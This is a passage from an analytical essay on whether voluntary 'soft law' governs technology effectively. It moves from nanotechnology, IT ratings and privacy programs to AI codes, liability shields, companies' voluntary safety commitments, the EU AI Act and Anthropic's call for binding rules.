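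Harris (2018), writing in the *McGill Journal of Law and Health*, took a much dimmer view of the outcome of earlier debates over stem cells, cloning and assisted reproduction, describing it as a patchwork of divergent national laws with "vague and toothless instruments at the international level". This is compatible with Marchant's example, because a journal can enforce its policy by rejecting papers. International declarations lack that means of enforcement, and journal policies don't reconcile national laws.

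### Negotiated rules in information technology

Thierer examined four areas of US policy: internet domain names, content ratings and child safety, privacy, and cybersecurity. Many of the rules came from what he calls multistakeholder processes, in which companies, officials, technical experts and campaigners negotiate a standard or practices. The government often set the general direction and left the details to the other participants. People had very different reasons to comply from one program to another.

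| Program | Who asked what of whom | Cost of ignoring it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | ICANN, a non-profit, sets rules for top-level domains such as .com | No place in the internet's shared naming system | The system kept working, and US government oversight ended in 2016 |
| Video game ratings | The games industry's board asks publishers to have games rated | Difficulty selling for the main consoles | The ratings have lasted since 1994 |
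| Website content labels | An industry association asked site owners to label their own pages | Almost none | Few sites took part, and the scheme ended |
| Do Not Track | A browser setting signalled to websites and advertisers that a user did not want tracking | Almost none | The parties never agreed on what it should require |
| Privacy practices | The Federal Trade Commission recommends ways to handle personal data | A possible enforcement case | The effect is uncertain |
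| Cybersecurity framework | A federal standards agency recommends ways to manage risk | Possibly higher insurance premiums | The agency revised it in 2018 |

The game ratings board had a limited number of commercial products to rate and needed the support of only a few powerful companies. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo built controls into their consoles that let parents block games by rating. The Internet Content Rating Association, founded in 1999, instead needed millions of website owners to label pages that changed constantly. Few did, so a parent's filter had to either block nearly the whole web or let through nearly everything without a label. Labelling a site therefore brought little benefit, and other owners had little reason to start. A similar system for privacy labels, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, also failed.

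The US Commerce Department brought companies and campaigners together to write privacy practices for mobile apps, drones and facial recognition. They produced a code for apps in 2013 and voluntary practices for drones in 2016, but privacy groups walked out of the facial recognition talks because companies would not accept the comprehensive restraints the groups wanted. Thierer concludes that soft law is more likely to produce lasting results on technical questions than on disputed values such as privacy and safety.

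He views soft law favourably overall, and thinks it has worked "surprisingly well" for domain names and has become the norm in US information technology. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), Thierer went further and called it "the new normal for technological governance". But widespread use does not show that soft law protects anyone, and Thierer mostly measures whether programs survive, spread and adapt.

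Domain names are the exception, because it is easy to observe that people who type an address reach the right site. For films and games, Thierer calls the ratings relatively effective "at least in terms of longevity, visibility, and adaptability". He does not show whether parents use them or whether children see less unsuitable material. In cybersecurity, he documents many organisations and guidelines but does not test whether they reduced successful attacks.

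The evidence on privacy is weaker still. Thierer admits that it is "impossible to know" how much the Federal Trade Commission's advice has influenced companies. He uses membership of the International Association of Privacy Professionals as a "rough proxy" for their efforts to comply. Membership rose from 20,000 in 2015 to 50,000 in 2019. But the European Union's binding data protection regulation took effect in 2018 and gave companies around the world a reason to hire privacy staff, and Thierer acknowledges that foreign hard law contributed to the growth. A larger privacy profession also does not necessarily mean that companies collect less data.

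Thierer argues that soft law should be compared with the realistic alternative, which may be no governance at all. This is a fair standard, and hard law also disappointed in some of his cases. For example, a 2003 federal statute against unsolicited email did little to stop it. By this standard, even a modest benefit could justify a voluntary program, but someone still has to show that it exists.

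### Which incentives had force

Publication and funding are strong incentives in academic science because researchers depend on both and a small number of institutions control them. Funders can demand safeguards before an experiment begins, while journals usually see the work after it is done. Neither has much influence over a company that pays for its own research and keeps its results as trade secrets.

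Insurance can reach such companies, but only if insurers check what their customers do. In cybersecurity, Thierer reports that insurers use the federal framework when deciding whom to cover and offer lower premiums to firms that adopt it. In nanotechnology, Marchant was still urging insurers to do something similar. One likely reason for the difference is that cyberattacks regularly lead to claims, whereas illness from a new material might take decades to appear, so insurers have little to base a price on.

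Reputation was the weakest incentive in the nanotechnology programs. Outsiders could rarely tell which companies managed their materials well. Some companies preferred not to be associated with nanotechnology, and joining a public program could harm their reputation.

Market access had the most visible effect in Thierer's cases. Game publishers need consoles, film producers need cinemas, and anyone who runs a top-level domain needs a place in ICANN's system. Thierer concedes that this form of soft law depends on concentrated private power, even though its supporters value it for being decentralised. Those who hold that power can also use it to enforce bad rules. Before the film industry adopted its current type of rating system in 1968, it enforced the Hays Code, a strict form of self-censorship meant partly to appease politicians. Under the code, filmmakers had to keep their work "wholesome"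 and "moral".

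## The lessons drawn for AI and how they have held up

Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas also concluded that incentives decide whether soft law works. Gutierrez explained in the Carnegie Council podcast in July 2021 that organisations in the successful programs followed soft law because they expected binding rules, wanted to prevent them, or stood to gain something else, such as a better reputation or protection against lawsuits. Marchant added that without such incentives, companies were better off ignoring a program, even one they publicly claimed to follow.

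### Why organisations followed soft law

When a government publishes guidance, companies may treat it as advance notice of a statute and start to comply. The Clean Charles water program fits this lesson, because it succeeded mainly while the authorities were threatening enforcement. The EPA's reporting program for nanomaterials is a counterexample, because companies also had reason to expect regulation, but any company that sent in data was helping the agency write the rules. The prospect of hard law seems to encourage compliance only if companies that comply early will be better off when the rules take effect.

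Gutierrez uses video game age ratings as the example of an industry using soft law to avoid hard law. ISO 14001 also appealed to businesses as a way to reduce pressure for regulation, but few American facilities sought certification. One likely reason is that if a voluntary program prevents regulation, every firm in the industry benefits, whether or not it joined, so a single factory can leave the expense to others. Game publishers could not do that because unrated games were hard to sell for the main consoles.

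Self-interest worked where someone controlled something that others needed, such as publication in leading journals for stem cell researchers or cheaper cybersecurity insurance for companies. Nanotechnology companies saw few benefits in reporting to the EPA. Marchant said in the podcast that insurers had "a huge impact" on how companies handled nanotechnology, but he gave no figures. In his article on nanotechnology and insurance, he was still urging insurers to take on that role. Almost any success could be attributed to self-interest in hindsight, so the idea helps program designers only if they can say in advance what a company would gain.

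### How soft law differed from hard law

Gutierrez and colleagues also set out to identify what distinguishes soft law from hard law. In *Soft law 2.0*, a later post for the OECD's AI policy website, the team answered that any organisation can start or amend a soft law program, that the program can cross borders, and that it is not binding. The quick founding of the Forest Stewardship Council shows the value of letting any organisation start a program. But the freedom to amend a program does not ensure that organisations will do so quickly, as the long gaps between editions of ISO 14001 show.

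Soft law is also harder to apply across borders in practice than in theory. ISO 14001 has certificate holders around the world, but few people knew about the European Commission's code for nanotechnology research. Marchant still cited that code as a useful government influence because it "gave companies something to target".

Marchant defends soft law partly by pointing to the failings of hard law. He recalled flaws in every program he worked on during ten years as a regulatory lawyer in Washington. Some kept smaller firms out of a market, some faced more noncompliance than the government could police, and some regulated products that no longer existed. This is one lawyer's experience, but it is a good reason to compare soft law with regulation as it works in practice.

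The team also advised people who run AI programs to win the support of top executives, give employees a safe way to raise concerns, and give independent groups an equal say in writing the rules. Marchant said programs without support from the top were much less effective. That may be true, but executives probably also support the programs that require the least of them, which would make their support look more useful than it is. An equal say doesn't guarantee results either. The Forest Stewardship Council gives its groups of members equal voting weight, but the evidence that it protects forests is weak.

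### The database of 634 AI programs

In the project's second phase, the team collected 634 soft law programs for AI published between 2001 and 2019. Gutierrez and Marchant reported in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that about 90% of them appeared between 2017 and 2019, and that governments created 36%. Private companies acting alone produced 23% of the American programs but only about 1% of the European ones.

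Most of the programs contained little that an auditor could check. The team classed 344 as recommendations or strategies and 158 as statements of principle, which together make up 79% of the total. Another 60 were standards, and only 16 were certification or voluntary programs. Most AI soft law of this period therefore lacked the outside auditors or reviewers that all the environmental programs Coglianese studied relied on.

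About 30% of the programs publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. The team sorted these mechanisms into a grid. Levers are actions an organisation can take, and roles are the people who carry them out. Both can be internal, using the organisation's own resources, or external, using third parties. Suppose a bank promises that its lending software will treat applicants fairly. It could use a mechanism from each cell:

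| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | Train loan staff and track refusals for each group of applicants | Hire an independent auditor to test the software |
| Roles | Put a senior executive in charge of fairness | Ask a committee of outside experts to review the bank's decisions |

A company can also use its influence over suppliers as an external lever, as Ford did when it required them to adopt ISO 14001.

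The database records what programs disclose about themselves and does not measure compliance. A program counts towards the 30% if its text provides for a committee, even if the committee never meets. The figure could also be too low because, as Gutierrez acknowledged, some organisations may have mechanisms they never made public. A national AI strategy may contain no specific requirements for companies, which leaves little to enforce. The team searched mainly for programs in English. It stopped at the end of 2019, so the collection predates the wide use of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

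### Soft Law 2.0

*Soft Law 2.0* (Marchant and Gutierrez, 2023) proposes building incentives and enforcement mechanisms into a program from the start, which it presents as an "agile and effective" way to govern AI. *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021) explains that an organisation must first be convinced that enforcement is in its own interest, and only then creates mechanisms to carry it out. A code for hiring software might therefore begin with an insurer that covers only companies following the code, and then add a yearly audit so that the insurer knows which ones do.

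The main difficulty is that a code's drafters can require an audit, but they cannot make an insurer, a journal or a legislature act on the result. Most of the incentives that worked in the older fields came from institutions that already had power over the people concerned. Companies can also ward off regulation by appearing to have a serious program. When Wallach raised this in the podcast, Marchant replied that it "absolutely" happens. Audits would make such deception harder, but as Coglianese warned, stricter entry requirements can reduce participation.

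Marchant and Gutierrez concede that soft law cannot solve every problem, but argue that AI needs some governance now and that statutes take years. In his article for Carnegie Council, Marchant adapted Winston Churchill's remark about democracy, suggesting that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. Mueller and Yoo (2026) similarly defend private AI standards as the most promising "second-best" approach, and point to the success of standards for earlier digital technologies. Thierer's cases support this defense on technical questions but much less on disputed values such as privacy. The argument also assumes that legislation will be slow. If legislators are able to act, a voluntary program that leads them to wait could leave the public worse off.

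### Private standards as a liability shield

Lawsuits could provide the incentive that many voluntary programs lack. In *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, Marchant and Jordan Buckwald propose that US states shield AI systems from liability if they conform to a recognised, comprehensive risk management standard. If a patient follows dangerous advice from a medical chatbot and sues, for example, the developer could show that its system met the standard. The claim would then fail or become harder to win, depending on the shield's strength. Marchant and Buckwald see this as a way for states to act while the federal government declines to regulate AI and threatens to override states that do.

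Some states have already moved in this direction. Fryc reports in *Incentives or Obligations?* that Texas gives companies a defence if they comply with the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or with another recognised framework. Colorado's original AI Act offered a similar defence, but a state working group removed the references to outside standards from its proposed revision. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product liability suits if they test and audit their systems and give the state attorney general information on training data, foreseeable risks and test results. A California bill, SB-813, would have gone further. According to The Dispatch, it would have protected developers that met a licensed private body's standards from all injury claims over harmful use of their systems.

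Such a shield could protect a company that followed every procedure and still released a harmful product, leaving the injured person to bear the loss. This concern is serious for process standards such as ISO 14001. Most of the bills also do not specify who decides which standards qualify, so companies might choose the easiest.

One answer is to make the shield partial. Marchant argues that, for self-driving cars, meeting a safety standard should count in a manufacturer's favour without settling the case, and failing to meet one should count against it. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he would give the standard most weight against punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Courts could still hold a manufacturer liable in cases like those Fryc cites, in which it had followed industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed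 to warn people or fix it. However, a weaker shield gives companies less reason to adopt the standard.

### How far companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024.

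The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret gets a zero. Some of the companies hardly develop models at all. Scores can also be too high because they credit a company with things it would have done anyway, a problem that also affects research on ISO 14001. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed after signing. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so it left out the mechanisms that Soft Law 2.0 calls for.

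The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. They include some of the best-known AI companies, so concern for their reputations may partly explain their scores. Membership may also be part of the explanation, because the indicators give credit for sharing information through a forum.

A later promise is easier to check. Twenty companies signed the commitments from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, agreeing to publish a safety framework and to withhold any model whose risks they could not keep below a set threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published a framework. This is stronger evidence of a broken promise than a low score for weight security, because a company that kept its promise to publish would have done so publicly.

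The commitments may still have had some effect. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies with published or announced frameworks, over half of them announced in 2025, although the prospect of legislation may also have encouraged companies to write them. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, but they found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

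### From ethics guidelines to the EU's AI Act

The European Union offers better evidence that soft law can prepare the way for hard law. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission asked developers to provide for human oversight, transparency and technical robustness. The AI Act of 2024 requires all three for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and lets authorities fine companies that do not comply. BIICL presents this as a case of soft law becoming hard law.

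The EPA's nanomaterials program depended on companies' cooperation, but the Commission could borrow ideas from the guidelines whether or not companies had followed them. The Act is therefore poor evidence that the guidelines changed what companies did between 2019 and 2024. The Commission might also have arrived at similar requirements without the guidelines.

In *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*, an extract from their database, Gutierrez and Marchant predicted that soft law would be the dominant form of AI governance "for the foreseeable future". In the EU, that dominance lasted only a few years, though Marchant pointed out in 2021 that the proposed law still relied on codes of conduct for lower-risk uses. The prediction has held up better for the US federal government, whose current framework for assessing AI risks is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists notes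 that companies face no legally enforceable penalty for departing from it.

### An AI company asks for binding rules

Some of the companies that would have to obey federal rules are now asking for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and measures to pace development at the frontier. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that Amodei wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one, and has suggested letting the government block training or releases.

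In his essay, Amodei still believes in voluntary action. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on others to adopt them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. They are acting from the self-interest that Gutierrez described, because they are competing for scarce talent. Amodei calls such effects "very strong", though he offers only his own experience as evidence. He also says that commercial competition creates a race to the bottom, and that AI is now advancing so fast that developers need to slow down. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, but Amodei wants a law that would bind its competitors too.

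Washington has shown little urgency. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's September warnings were running into "political intransigence", and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. This weakens two of the incentives Gutierrez identified, because a company that doubts Congress will pass federal rules has little reason to prepare for them or try to avoid them.

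VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Audits and embedded evaluators would cost Anthropic a small share of its revenue but could be a heavy burden for a new competitor. A slowdown might also protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

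But Amodei's plan would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which is a large risk to take to hinder smaller rivals. Whatever his motives, whether the law served Anthropic would depend on who set the standards, which companies they covered, and whether the evaluators were independent. The danger of capture is also not a reason to prefer soft law, since companies often write their own voluntary commitments and decide for themselves whether they have kept them. Karpf is as suspicious of Amodei's influence as Sacks is, but he wants regulation and doubts that the AI industry should be allowed to police itself.
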